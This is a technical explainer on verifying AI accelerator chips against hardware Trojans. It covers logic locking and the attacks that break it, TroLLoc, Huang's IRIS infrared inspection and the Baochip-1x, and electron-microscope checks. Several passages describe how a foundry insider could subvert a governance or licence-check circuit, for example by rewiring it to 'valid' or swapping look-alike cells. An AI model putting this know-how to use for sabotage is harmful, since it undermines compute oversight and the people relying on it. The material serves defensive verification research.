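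Some designers switched to multiplexers, gates that pass on one of two input wires depending on the key bit. The gate itself doesn't reveal the key bit, but an attacker can still guess the correct wire from the surrounding circuit. MuxLink does this by training a neural network on the unlocked parts of the same chip, and Karn and colleagues report accuracies of up to 100 per cent. They also mention a program that can identify the purpose of a block of logic while it is still locked. This is a particular problem for Trojan defence, because an attacker can find the licence check without the key.

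All of these attacks assume that the read-proof memory keeps the key hidden. Engels, Hoffmann and Paar challenged this assumption in *The End of Logic Locking?* (2019). They argued that researchers had been testing locks against an unrealistically weak opponent, and that no published scheme would stop piracy by a foundry that could also attack the chip physically. However well the memory protects the key, the key's bits must reach the key gates as ordinary signals on wires, and the foundry knows where every wire is. This objection is more fundamental than the satisfiability attack because a better arrangement of gates doesn't solve the problem.

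### Locks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still proposing new locks and breaking them. SCONE, presented in 2025, builds on SFLL by adding inputs computed from the original ones. Its designers argued that adding m inputs to the original n would increase the number of combinations an attacker had to search from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ. Saha and colleagues showed that the number stays at 2ⁿ, because the original inputs determine the extra ones. In their small example, a circuit with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ gets two more, x₁ XOR x₂ and x₂ XOR x₃, but only eight of the 32 five-bit patterns can occur. If the chip computes the extra inputs itself, an attacker can also work out the formulas by trying n suitable inputs and solving a set of linear equations. This succeeded on every circuit the team tried, including an ARM Cortex-M0 processor. It doesn't reveal the unlocking key, but it removes the advantage that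 SCONE was supposed to add. The team suggests non-linear formulas instead, which so far resist the same attacks.

Karn and colleagues propose encrypting the circuit. They rewrite it using only two types of gate, record the types as a string of 0s and 1s, encrypt the string and build the circuit that the encrypted string describes. A second circuit corrects the outputs. The scheme did better than earlier locks against attackers who have no working chip, the only kind Karn and colleagues consider. But their equations imply that a wrong key can only invert an output or leave it correct. An attacker with a working chip could therefore learn from one query which outputs to invert, and would then have a working key.

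Other recent designs also borrow from cryptography. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) reports that existing attacks broke four well-known types of lock with little computing effort but found no key for SOHNI, a scheme that includes a small block cipher. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) describes an approach meant to limit the damage from a leaked key, which in a traditional lock can expose the entire design. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) tests locks whose key bits come from a stream cipher.

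Newer locking schemes may turn out to be better, but the field's tests make it hard to tell. A new scheme has usually survived only the attacks that its own designers tried. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) found that some researchers chose the strength of a lock by allowing 5 per cent extra area, while others picked a key length such as 128 bits. Karn and colleagues still use two families of small test circuits, one from 1985, because most earlier results are for those circuits.

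### TroLLoc

Locking might work better against Trojans than against piracy, because a pirate can wait until working chips are on sale, while a foundry insider who wants to alter the first batch has to act before any exist. *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its defence on this difference. It assumes an honest designer and a foundry insider who has the locked layout, knows how the scheme works and wants to add a Trojan made of standard cells.

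Each key bit in TroLLoc sets whether a locked gate acts as itself or as its inverse, such as AND or NAND. The designer starts with the storage elements an attacker would most like to reach, such as those holding an encryption key. Software then lays out the chip and counts the remaining gaps. In a second round, it locks as many other gates as will fit, giving priority to signals that rarely change because these make the best triggers. It avoids paths where the added delay would slow the chip too much.

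The locks fill most of the gaps where a Trojan could go. (Filling gaps can also make additions visible to infrared inspection.) An attacker can delete ordinary filler cells to make room, as Perez and Pagliarini did, but deleting a lock without knowing its key bit may break the circuit. Earlier locks against Trojans were added to the netlist without regard to the layout, so they made triggers harder to build but didn't prevent an insider from using the empty space.

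Wang and colleagues tested two versions, one with multiplexers and one with XOR and XNOR gates, on 12 small designs for a 45 nm process. The designs needed 214 to 2,746 key bits. Cells filled 48 to 86 per cent of the transistor layer before locking and 94 to 99 per cent afterwards. Power use rose by about 18 per cent on average, and some designs missed their speed targets by up to 3 per cent of the clock period.

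They then tried to insert nine Trojans into two of the designs with commercial software:

| Version | Insertion harder than before | Of these, impractical |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplexers | 7 of 9 | 4 |
| XOR and XNOR gates | 8 of 9 | 6 |

"Impractical" here means that the altered layout broke more than 25 manufacturing rules or missed its timing by a wide margin. A patient attacker might fix some of these errors by hand. But the test probably understates the benefit, because the Trojans did not have to work around the lock. An attacker who finds the register holding a secret still doesn't know whether its output is inverted.

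The insider might first try to guess the key. Against the multiplexer version, MuxLink was right on about 53 per cent of the bits it attempted, barely better than chance. The XOR version was easier to guess. A program called OMLA got 69 per cent of its bits right, because the designs contained many more NAND than AND gates and it could guess the more common type. Locking equal numbers of each reduced this to 56 per cent, but left some layouts less full. The insertion tests appear to have used the unbalanced layouts, on which OMLA got more than 75 per cent of the bits right. The XOR version's best results against Trojans and its best results against guessing therefore probably come from different layouts.

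The largest of these designs had about 16,500 cells, far fewer than an AI accelerator. An accelerator's designer could lock only the governance circuit to limit the added power use, but an attacker could then use empty space elsewhere on the chip. TroLLoc also isn't meant to stop an insider who changes the doping of existing transistors. Its main assumption holds only for the first batch, because the foundry can later buy a working accelerator and run the satisfiability attack.

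### Locked chips and the verifier

Like split manufacturing, locking gives a verifier some reason to think that the silicon follows the layout, but it also hides information the verifier needs. An inspector who images a locked chip can at best confirm that it matches the locked layout. In the two-gate example, that layout can implement four different functions, depending on the key, and only one of them enforces the licence correctly. The key is stored in a memory designed to prevent anyone, including inspectors, from reading it.

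In TroLLoc, the chip loads its key every time it starts. Someone could therefore have the chip inspected with one key and run it with another, without changing the silicon. Replaceable firmware causes the same problem, but people don't normally think of logic gates as something an owner can update.

The maker could give the verifier the key. The verifier could then insert the key's values into the netlist, simplify the result and compare it with the published source code. It would still have to inspect the silicon, because the right key doesn't rule out an added circuit or an altered transistor. It would also have to confirm that each delivered chip holds that key. If wrong keys cause frequent errors, a few test calculations would probably be enough. They would not be enough for a lock like SARLock, where a wrong key changes the output for only one input. A SARLock circuit with a wrong key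 behaves like a hardware Trojan. If it sits on the output of a licence check, for example, the check works normally except when it receives one particular 64-bit value, known to whoever chose the key, and then it gives the opposite answer.

Publishing the governance circuit's source code also weakens its lock. The satisfiability attack needs a working chip only to find the correct output for each input, and anyone with the source code can get that by simulation. The foundry could therefore attack the lock before making any chips, which would remove TroLLoc's advantage with the first batch. Locks on unpublished parts of the accelerator would not have this problem, but the governance circuit is the part a saboteur would most want to understand, and it's small enough for the attack to be a realistic threat.

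### A key supplied by the verifier

The verifier can't easily solve this by choosing the key itself. The key has to match the gates that the designer inserts, so no one can pick it after the design is finished. If the verifier tells the maker which key to use, the maker knows it. If the verifier inserts the key gates, it needs the maker's netlist, and a maker who sees the locked version can recover the key by comparing it with the original. To keep the locked version secret, the verifier would have to take over the layout work and deal with the foundry directly, which few chip companies would allow.

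A verifier's key would be more useful for counting chips, though counting them wouldn't reveal what their circuits do. The foundry couldn't secretly sell extra working chips, and a body that activated every accelerator would have a full list of them, as long as the maker didn't activate others with its own copy of the key. But that body could also refuse to activate chips, and China objected to the H20 because it feared that kind of control.

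Look-up tables and reprogrammable blocks are more promising. The foundry would make a blank block, and after delivery the verifier would load a configuration it had built from the published source code, so it would know what the block was supposed to compute. If the verifier varied the arrangement from chip to chip, even a foundry that knew the published design would not know which part of the block would hold the licence check.

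The verifier would still have to trust or inspect the blank block, including the circuit that loads it, and would need to know that the rest of the accelerator couldn't bypass it. Reprogrammable logic is also much larger and slower than fixed gates, which would be a serious drawback if the accelerator needed ten thousand copies of the block, as in Petrie's proposal. The block would also have to prevent later changes. Otherwise the chip's owner could replace the verifier's configuration with one that approves every licence.

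## Infrared inspection through the back of the chip

Accreditation, split manufacturing and logic locking do not include examining the finished chip. The cheapest way for a verifier to get evidence from the silicon itself is to photograph it in infrared light through the back of the chip. This does not destroy the chip, which can stay on its circuit board.

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer in Singapore, has been developing such a method since 2023, which he calls IRIS (infra-red, in situ). He wants people who keep passwords and keys on a device to be able to check its chips without trusting the companies that sold them. A verifier's position is much closer to theirs than to that of the designers and government customers behind the other methods.

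### How light passes through silicon

Silicon absorbs light if each photon carries enough energy to free an electron from its bond in the crystal. The threshold is about 1.12 electronvolts, or a wavelength of about 1,100 nm. Visible light carries more energy than that, so silicon blocks it. Between 1,000 and 1,100 nm, silicon absorbs only part of the light. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) compares silicon to a pane of glass at wavelengths above 1,100 nm.

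Ordinary camera sensors are also made of silicon, so they can't detect light that passes freely through a chip. Huang therefore works in the narrow band where the chip lets enough light through and the sensor can still detect some of it. At 1,000 nm, the sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and 0.3 mm of silicon passes about a tenth of the light. This makes the image around a hundred times dimmer than in visible light, and he compensates with a stronger lamp and exposures of several seconds.

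The equipment can be simple. A companion post, bunniestudios' *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), describes how Huang converted a $180 inspection camera by removing its infrared-blocking filter. He lights the chip with LEDs at 1,050 to 1,070 nm. At shorter wavelengths, glare from the chip's surface hides the circuits, and above 1,100 nm the camera picks up too little light.

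Infrared light enters through the plain back of the silicon and reflects off the lowest metal, mostly M1, which connects the transistors inside each gate. The image shows standard cells as small blobs and memories as regular blocks, but very little of the higher wiring between gates. Photographing the front would not help, because the top layers are mostly a grid that distributes power.

### Scanning a whole chip

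Huang took his first images by hand and picked the sharp ones from dozens of blurred ones. About a year later he had a machine that could scan whole chips in minutes, described in bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. A motorised frame moves an infrared microscope over the chip, and a separate stage makes fine focus adjustments. The control software scores the sharpness of a small part of each picture, according to bunniestudios' *Control and Autofocus Software for Chip-Level Microscopy*.

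Two movable lamps light the chip from the side. The circuits are so fine that they scatter light like a hologram, so the image changes with the angle of the light. Huang explains in *Designing The Light Source for IRIS* (bunniestudios) that the machine therefore has to control the direction of the light as precisely as the position of the microscope. Otherwise, two pictures of the same circuit could look different.

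Each picture covers a patch 0.8 mm wide, so a chip of a couple of dozen square millimetres takes a few hundred pictures. Software then joins them by matching the overlaps. This is harder than stitching a landscape panorama because chips contain large areas of identical cells, and the software can align pictures one cell off. In bunniestudios' *Automated Stitching of Chip Images*, Huang describes checking the top and left edges by hand before the program stitches the rest.

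Huang reports that scanning takes seconds per square millimetre, which would mean about an hour for an H100's main die. He also reports that each picture takes up to ten seconds. At that speed, the scan would take about a day if the die needed as many pictures per square millimetre as his smaller chips. Either time would be acceptable for checking a sample of accelerators, but a day per chip would be too slow for checking every unit in a large data centre.

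The slides for Huang's late 2024 talk *IRIS* give the cost as under €300 for a hand-operated set-up and about €5,000 for the automatic one. Huang expects a few people with automatic machines to publish reference images, and everyone else to compare their own chips with these images using cheaper equipment.

### The resolution limit

The detail in a microscope image depends on the wavelength of the light and on the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it collects. A common formula for the smallest distance at which two points still look separate is:

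0.61 × wavelength / numerical aperture

For light of 1,050 nm and a lens with an aperture of 0.7, this gives 0.61 × 1,050 / 0.7, or about 915 nm. An example in Teledyne Photometrics' *Resolution*, a technical note from a camera maker, matches a slightly more generous rule, half the wavelength divided by the aperture. That would put the limit at 750 nm. Whichever rule is used, the limit is hundreds of times larger than the number in a modern node's name, but the more useful comparison is with the size of a gate:

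| Node | Approximate size of a simple gate | Visible at 915 nm |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 3 micrometres tall | Single gates, as blurred spots |
| 22 nm | Just under 0.8 micrometres tall | Small groups of gates |
| 5 nm generation (H100) | 0.2 micrometres on a side | Patches of about 20 gates |

The last row is calculated from the H100's average transistor density, at which a four-transistor gate fills a square 200 nm wide. About 20 of these gates fit into a square 915 nm wide. One of Petrie's security blocks would be only about 22 of these larger squares across.

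A better lens would help up to a point. In air, the numerical aperture can't exceed 1. An immersion lens can exceed that by filling the gap between lens and chip with a material that has a higher refractive index, and the best choice here is a silicon lens pressed against the back of the chip. Silicon has a refractive index of about 3.5, so the aperture could in theory reach 3.5, lowering the resolution limit to 183 nm, about the width of one gate on an H100. An inspector might then be able to count gates, but could hardly tell one type from another.

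A reader of Huang's blog passed on a guess that such a lens could resolve 50 to 65 nm in a confocal microscope, which blocks out-of-focus light. Nobody in the discussion had tested this, and that resolution is far finer than the formula allows even for a perfect lens. Huang liked the idea of a silicon lens but said he knew nothing about making one and that his priority for now was keeping the method cheap.

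More expensive equipment can produce clearer images. In April 2026 Huang published images of a 22 nm chip that another laboratory had taken with a Hamamatsu laser microscope at a wavelength of 1,300 nm. In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), he acknowledges that they are clearer than his own despite the longer wavelength. An older Hamamatsu model cost roughly a million dollars. A state could easily afford one, but the microscope would still need a special lens to resolve single gates on an accelerator.

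### Counting gates

On a 130 nm chip with an open design, Huang overlaid the map of standard cells on the infrared image and could match the cells to blobs in the image. He writes that IRIS has "a reasonable chance" of counting every gate on such a chip. But in April 2024 he had not yet written the software to count gates automatically, and at the end of that year he was still trying to train a neural network to do it.

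At 22 nm, one gate may cover only a few pixels. Huang estimates that he can measure the number of gates in a region closely enough to rule out more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops, storage elements that hold one bit each. Grinding had left fine ridges on the back of this chip that blurred the image, so a polished chip might allow a tighter limit.

A couple of dozen flip-flops take up as much room as a hundred or more simple gates, enough for an attacker to add a circuit that recognises one particular 64-bit trigger. So even at 22 nm, the images alone cannot rule out a dangerous Trojan.

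In his 2024 talk, Huang sorted possible attacks by how hard they are to detect. The easiest is a misrepresented product, which a buyer can spot at home with tools costing less than $1,000. A network chip with an extra processor and several kilobytes of memory for recording traffic is harder, and detecting it takes tools costing $1,000 to $10,000. He estimated that an attacker could develop such a chip for less than $300,000 on an older process. IRIS would show the extra blocks clearly if the inspector had an image of a clean chip.

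The next kind adds ten to a hundred gates to a processor, for example to bypass its memory protection. Huang calls this "probably detectable", because layout software would normally shift the neighbouring gates to make room. But a careful attacker can hold the neighbours in place. Perez and Pagliarini did something similar in their attack by replacing filler cells with the Trojan. Huang also concedes that an attacker may be able to fake the appearance of particular gate types, so an inspector could rely only on the number of gates.

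### Changes to the wiring

IRIS can't detect an attack that changes only the wiring above M1. Huang's example is an encryption circuit that scrambles data in 14 rounds, using the same gates each time. A small change to the wires that control when the circuit stores its result could mean that only two of the rounds affect that result. The chip would still decrypt its own messages correctly, take the usual time and use the usual power, but the encryption would be easy to break. The change might involve only vias, so every gate would look normal.

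An attacker could do the same to a governance circuit by permanently wiring the output of a licence check to "valid". All the circuit's gates would still be in the right places. IRIS also misses altered doping, and could easily miss the paired cells that Dorschel and colleagues found to look alike even under an electron microscope.

One possible answer is to protect the important wires when designing the chip. Trippel and colleagues surround them with guard wires, so that nobody can attach a Trojan without moving or cutting a guard wire. The chip's owner can then send an electrical pulse down each guard wire and measure the reflection, which changes if someone has altered the wire. Trippel and colleagues report an overhead of about 1 per cent. However, they trust the designer. Their method stops attackers from tapping a protected wire from outside, but it wouldn't help if the designer had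 connected the licence check incorrectly.

### Pairing images with scan chains

Huang's main solution to the limited resolution is to test the chip electrically as well. Tests through the scan chain can check individual gates and wires, which the camera can't resolve. But a compromised chip could detect that it is being tested and produce the same outputs as a genuine one.

Faking the answers takes extra circuitry. If someone has altered a piece of logic, the chip also needs an unaltered copy to produce the correct answers, and more gates to detect the test and switch between the two. Let f be the smallest amount of extra logic needed to fake the test, and h the largest amount that could go undetected in the infrared images. If f is larger than h, a chip that passes both the test and the infrared inspection can't be faking its answers.

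The designer can raise f by making the test harder to fake. Huang suggests a checksum that mixes values from the chip's normal operation with values from the test, so that a fake has to keep track of both. Each extra bit the fake has to store needs about one more flip-flop and a few gates. If the images can miss 24 flip-flops, a test that forces a fake to store 64 extra bits would, in theory, be enough.

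In 2023 Huang estimated that a few bits would be enough for IRIS to detect a fake at 28 nm, but his later figure of a couple of dozen flip-flops at 22 nm suggests that this was optimistic. For the most advanced nodes, he now expects that IRIS could reliably detect a fake only if it needed hundreds of gates. To make a fake need that many, he would split the scan chain into many segments and feed them unpredictable patterns at the same time. Running the test at high speed also means the inspector only has to search for extra logic nearby, because signals from distant gates would arrive too late.

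This argument, though, covers only changes that the test would otherwise expose. A Trojan that activates only on a rare trigger doesn't have to fake anything, because the chip gives the right answers until the trigger occurs. The A2 Trojan takes up two cells, far below any limit that IRIS could set. Huang accepts that the combined method gives only a probability, since no test covers every pattern. He would like a mathematical proof of how much logic a fake needs, but has not produced one.

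The pairing also requires the maker's cooperation. Chip companies keep their test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before selling the chip, because the chain can expose everything stored inside. Disabling it also makes a logic lock harder to break, so the buyer of a locked chip probably can't test it. Huang suggests letting the buyer run the test first and then permanently disable the scan chain.

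### The Baochip-1x

In 2026 Huang began selling the Baochip-1x, a small security processor that he designed with IRIS in mind and that TSMC makes at 22 nm. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, the sales page for the chip's circuit board, advertises a package that makes infrared inspection easier. Huang says in bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* that hundreds of samples have gone out and that he hopes to have a few thousand more to sell. The chip has its own mask set, so production could grow to millions.

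The design is only partly open. Anyone can read and simulate the source code of the parts that compute on data. The closed parts include the internal bus, the USB connection and analogue components such as the voltage regulators. Huang describes these as effectively wires, whose output an outsider can compare with their input, but admits he can't rule out a backdoor in them.

To save money, Huang added his processors to unused space on a chip that the company Crossbar was already developing. The same silicon contains both the Arm processor used in Crossbar's version and the open one used in Huang's. An infrared image can show that both processors are there, but it can't confirm that one is switched off. Accelerator makers also disable parts of their chips, so a verifier would face the same problem on a much larger scale.

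Huang used the chip to study hidden memory. An attacker could add a few kilobytes of memory that become available only after a secret sequence of commands. Software would almost never find them, and they would not noticeably change the chip's size or power use. But even the smallest ordinary memory block is large in an infrared image, so an inspector can count the blocks and compare the number with the source code.

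An attacker could instead enlarge an existing block, but extra columns in a memory would stand out. Memory cells form a grid, and each column has supporting circuits along the edge that are wide enough to see. For example, one of the chip's memories stores 1,024 words of 32 bits, and its image shows the circuits for 16 bits on each side of a central spine.

The memory rows are too fine to count. Huang thinks that someone who added rows while working from the netlist would still be caught, because adding even one row to a full memory requires another level of address circuitry. An insider at the foundry could make a smaller change by hand, which Huang thinks is probably, but not certainly, detectable at 22 nm.

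He concludes that with inspection, an attacker could hide only a few dozen bytes of memory instead of several kilobytes. That is still enough to hold a cryptographic key. He can't count memory rows at 22 nm, which casts doubt on his 2023 claim that he could measure memories to within a few rows or columns even below 10 nm.

The Baochip-1x shows that a separate governance chip could be open to this kind of inspection. For the most advanced chips, Huang recommends moving the main keys and encryption to an external device made on an older process. He thinks such a device could handle about 10 gigabits a second. It could store keys and sign reports for an accelerator, but it would be too slow to carry all of the accelerator's traffic, which Petrie and colleagues want their guarantee processor to do.

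### Design choices that help

Most of the useful measures are cheap if the designer plans for them. The back of the chip should have a mirror finish, with no paint or plastic over it. Many high-performance chips already have thinned, polished backs because this improves cooling. The silicon should also be lightly doped. Huang finds that the heavily doped silicon in Intel's chips scatters too much light, and suspects the same of chips from SMIC, China's largest foundry. If he is right, it would be harder for the United States to inspect SMIC's accelerators than for China to inspect Nvidia's.

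The designer can also make empty space easier to monitor by placing marker cells there, with metal shapes that reflect infrared strongly and form a known pattern. If an attacker replaced some of them with gates, the pattern would change. A reader of Huang's blog similarly proposed covering unused areas with a pattern in M1. The attacker would need that layer to connect any added gates, and so would have to remove part of the pattern. At the density of an H100, though, one missing marker cell would be too small to see.

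Another option is to fill the gaps with working gates and connect them into a self-test that fails if someone removes them. Trippel and colleagues object that this works only if it fills every gap, which they consider infeasible. TroLLoc later filled 94 to 99 per cent of the space on some small designs, so the approach may be practical for a governance circuit, though perhaps not for a whole accelerator. However, 1 per cent of free space can still be enough for a two-cell Trojan.

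Chips also contain spare gates, which engineers can later connect to fix a bug by changing only a few wiring masks. An attacker could use these gates instead of adding new ones, so the infrared image would stay the same. Huang's solution, based on earlier research, is to connect the spare gates to the scan chain, so that the test results change if someone uses one for another purpose.

### Obstacles in current accelerators

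IRIS needs a clear view of the back of the silicon. A metal lid or cooler blocks that view, but an inspector can remove both. Stacked dies are a bigger problem because the camera can image only the top one. In a memory stack beside an accelerator's main die, the memory dies therefore hide the stack's base die, which contains logic.

Power wiring on the back of the chip is an even bigger obstacle to infrared inspection. Most chips carry power and signals through the same metal layers on the front. Intel's 18A process moves the power wiring to the back, where it covers the transistors. Huang says IRIS doesn't work on such chips, and that he knows of no reliable way to check the most advanced ones except a form of X-ray imaging.

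Nvidia's current accelerators do not have this wiring, although a commenter on his blog claimed that nearly all recent high-end processors do. TSMC makes these accelerators on its 5 and 3 nm generations, which still supply power from the front. Its announced A16 process will supply power from the back.

The following assessment rests on how the chips are built, and not on scans of them:

| Accelerator | What an infrared camera could reach |
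|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H20 | The main die, with the cooler removed |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Both main dies, with the cooler and any lid removed |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | The main dies on the same terms, in less detail |
| AMD MI300 series | The upper computing dies, but not the dies beneath them |
| Any chip on Intel 18A or TSMC A16 | None of the circuits on that die |

Huang's blog includes Fritzchens Fritz's infrared photograph of the die in Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a 5 nm graphics processor. The photograph suggests that infrared light can get through the back of a large Nvidia die, but it doesn't show how small a change an inspector would notice. Huang's own research concentrates on chips made at 180, 130 and 22 nm.

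Infrared inspection may therefore work on leading accelerators for only a few more years, unless their makers keep the governance circuit on a separate die. Power wiring on the back makes chips faster and more efficient, so makers are unlikely to give it up to allow inspection.

### Infrared inspection for an outsider

A foreign state could buy or build the equipment, train its own staff and inspect the accelerators in its own data centres. It would not have to accept another government's certificate or send chips to a foreign laboratory. It could also inspect the same chips it uses, whereas destructive methods can be used only on samples.

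IRIS is most useful for checking that all units are the same. If a foundry had used a second mask set with an extra block of several thousand gates, units from the two sets should look different. A buyer abroad could also compare an exported accelerator with one sold in the United States to look for a large circuit that the maker added only for export. Small differences would be harder to interpret, because lighting, dirt and ordinary variation between chips also affect the image.

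The method provides weaker evidence that the silicon follows the layout. It can show that a governance circuit is in the right place and about the right size, if the maker has published the circuit's location and size. An H100 that passed this check could still contain hundreds of extra gates and any number of wiring changes.

China could have used infrared imaging to look for unexpected large blocks in the H20, but without Nvidia's layout, inspectors would not have known which blocks to expect.

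Huang hopes that even modest use of IRIS would deter attackers, because hardly anyone inspects chips now. This is plausible for counterfeiters and anyone who adds a large circuit. A state that can get someone into a foundry would probably change the wiring instead, which IRIS can't detect.

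## Electron-microscope inspection

A scanning electron microscope can show individual gates and wires that an infrared camera blurs together. It sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across a surface and measures the electrons that come back from each point, with each point becoming one pixel of the image. The beam penetrates only a short distance, so the inspector has to strip the chip down to the layer of interest, which destroys the chip.

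An inspector can reach the transistors directly from the back of the chip and see which standard cell sits where. The inspector can also work from the front, removing the metal layers one at a time and imaging each one, which is called delayering. This reveals the wiring as well but takes much more work.

### Opening the package and removing layers

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on recovering circuits from finished hardware, describes the usual procedure. Acid dissolves most plastic packages, and a milling machine removes metal lids. The inspector then often cuts through all the layers of one chip, destroying it, to learn each layer's material and thickness. The results determine whether the inspector removes layers with liquid chemicals, by polishing, or with an ion beam in a vacuum.

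The surface has to stay flat as layers are removed. If it tilts, one corner of the image shows the third metal layer while another already shows the second. The inspector must also stop before damaging the next layer. Mistakes can't be undone, so a perfect result takes several samples of the same chip. In *Trojan Scanner*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Florida, Asadi (2021) says that recovering the full circuit takes 50 to 100 chips and months of work. Scanning only the transistor layer takes one chip and several hours, though Asadi's example is a small chip made on an old process.

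For that shorter job, Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, milled into the package and then dissolved the silicon from behind with choline hydroxide to expose the underside of the transistor layer. The H100's main die already has its back facing up, which should help. On chips with power wiring on the back, such as those made on Intel's 18A process, the inspector would have to remove that wiring first. The wiring would block an infrared camera, but here it only adds work.

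A higher-voltage beam reaches a little deeper. According to Asadi's slides, seeing the first metal layer from the back takes 15 kilovolts. Seeing the second requires either removing more material or using 25 to 30 kilovolts, which blurs the image slightly.

### From thousands of images to a list of suspects

Each image covers a tiny part of the chip, so a full scan produces thousands of images. Puschner and colleagues overlapped neighbouring images by 10 per cent. Software matches the overlaps to position each image next to its neighbours, and can then adjust the whole mosaic to even out the remaining errors.

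The inspector next lines up the mosaic with the layout. A view from the back is a mirror image, so the inspector first has to flip and rotate one of the two. Puschner and colleagues found that shifting and scaling were then not enough, because stitching errors had made the rectangular chip slightly trapezoidal in the mosaic. They corrected this with a perspective transformation, which let them use the layout's coordinates to cut out a picture of every cell.

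Their software ran two tests on these pictures. To find added cells, it searched the areas where the layout has only filler for the bright spots that vias leave in the image, since logic cells have vias and filler cells should not. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of that cell type and flagged those that differed too much. A person then has to check every flagged cell and decide whether the cause is dust, a poor image or a real change.

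According to Dorschel and colleagues, the reference picture in the second test was the first example of each cell type that the software found. The test would therefore have missed an attack that changed every example of a rare type, because the changed cells would all have matched each other. An inspector who has the foundry's library can avoid this by checking each cell against its intended design.

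### Forty planted changes

In their experiment, presented in 2023, Puschner and colleagues used four chips that one of them, Thorben Moos, had designed, each made on a different process. Since nobody could alter the finished chips, a "red team" altered the design files instead, which creates the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. It made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four imitated a logic cell added in place of filler, and six imitated a logic cell swapped for another of the same size. The "blue team" received the chips and the altered files and had to find the differences.

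| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area compared | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

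The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. Ruhr University Bochum's press release *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that at 28 nm one speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells, and suggests that a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips would improve the results. Steffen Becker, a member of the team, said in an interview published by the trade fair COMPAMED that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars. He thought the procedure was worthwhile only for someone who already had a concrete suspicion.

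The team found all 16 added cells, which is encouraging because the rogue employee Perez and Pagliarini describe would leave behind an added circuit. Even very small additions seem to be visible. Asadi's slides include back-side images of an added inverter and of a capacitor like the one in the A2 Trojan, which an infrared camera cannot see.

At 28 nm, the method missed replaced cells in three of six attempts, which is too small a sample to estimate reliably how often it fails. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. The red team also placed its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would look for replacements that are hard to see.

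### Gates with the same appearance

In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reexamined these images to find out how hard such replacements could be to see. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. Their software flags a cell if its vias fit another type better than the type named in the layout.

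This method detected all 24 replaced cells in the original experiment. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, because bright flaws in those images looked like vias. The paper's introduction claims an improvement at three of the four nodes, but its table shows improvement at only two. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together because their errors have different causes.

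The reanalysis is weaker evidence than the original experiment in that it was probably not blind, since three of its authors had worked on the first study. With no misses in 24 attempts, a true miss rate of up to about 12 per cent would still be plausible, even for randomly chosen swaps.

An attacker who chooses swaps carefully can raise the miss rate to 100 per cent. Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cell types that have the same width but different functions. They scored each pair by the share of vias that coincide, so two cells with 16 vias between them, 12 of which coincide, score 0.75. Five pairs at 28 nm, one at 40 nm and one at 90 nm scored exactly 1. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. A sharper image of the vias would not help distinguish the cells in pairs that score 1, because their via patterns are identical.

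Those five pairs involve nine types of cell. By the paper's counts, the 28 nm chip contained about 9,600 cells of these types, which is less than 1 per cent of the total but still gives an attacker plenty of choice. For their Ibex backdoor, which gives all software full privileges, Dorschel and colleagues needed to swap only three cells at 65 nm and two at 28 nm. They did not have the altered processors manufactured. This backdoor has no trigger, so a test that tries a forbidden operation would expose it. But a licence check also depends on a yes-or-no signal, which a single inverted gate in the wrong place could reverse.

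The average score was 0.5 at 28 nm and between 0.35 and 0.37 at the three older nodes. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even more alike on newer processes, as the patterns become more regular. That is plausible, but their data included only one 28 nm library and nothing newer.

They also propose barring the look-alike cells from the design. Layout software accepts a list of forbidden cells and can usually build the same logic another way. When they barred the nine types, each in eight variants, the 28 nm processor grew by 0.013 per cent, used 0.022 per cent more power and lost 0.047 per cent in timing. An attacker could still take a barred cell from the foundry's library, but it would no longer resemble any cell in the layout. Finding the pairs took about a day of computing on a laptop and a few hours of manual checking, and has to be done only once per library. A verifier with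 the layout could also check that the designer had not used the barred cells.

Dorschel and colleagues looked only at swaps between cells of the same library, and only in images taken from the back of the chip. They did not consider changes to the upper wiring, which these images don't show, or to the doping. They also did not check whether electrical tests would catch the swaps.

### Altered doping

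Changes in doping are visible under an electron microscope, but Sugawara and colleagues needed up to 16 times as many images to see them as for a metal layer. Imaging the 28 nm chip took 36 hours in the Bochum experiment. At that pace, 16 times as many images would take 24 days, for less than a square millimetre. Dorschel and colleagues expect uniformly good images of this kind across a whole die to be costly and difficult to get.

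An inspection that looks only at vias misses altered doping, which leaves the vias where they were. Checking one example of each cell type wouldn't be enough either, since an attacker may have altered a single cell out of thousands. So the inspector needs a second pass over every cell that matters.

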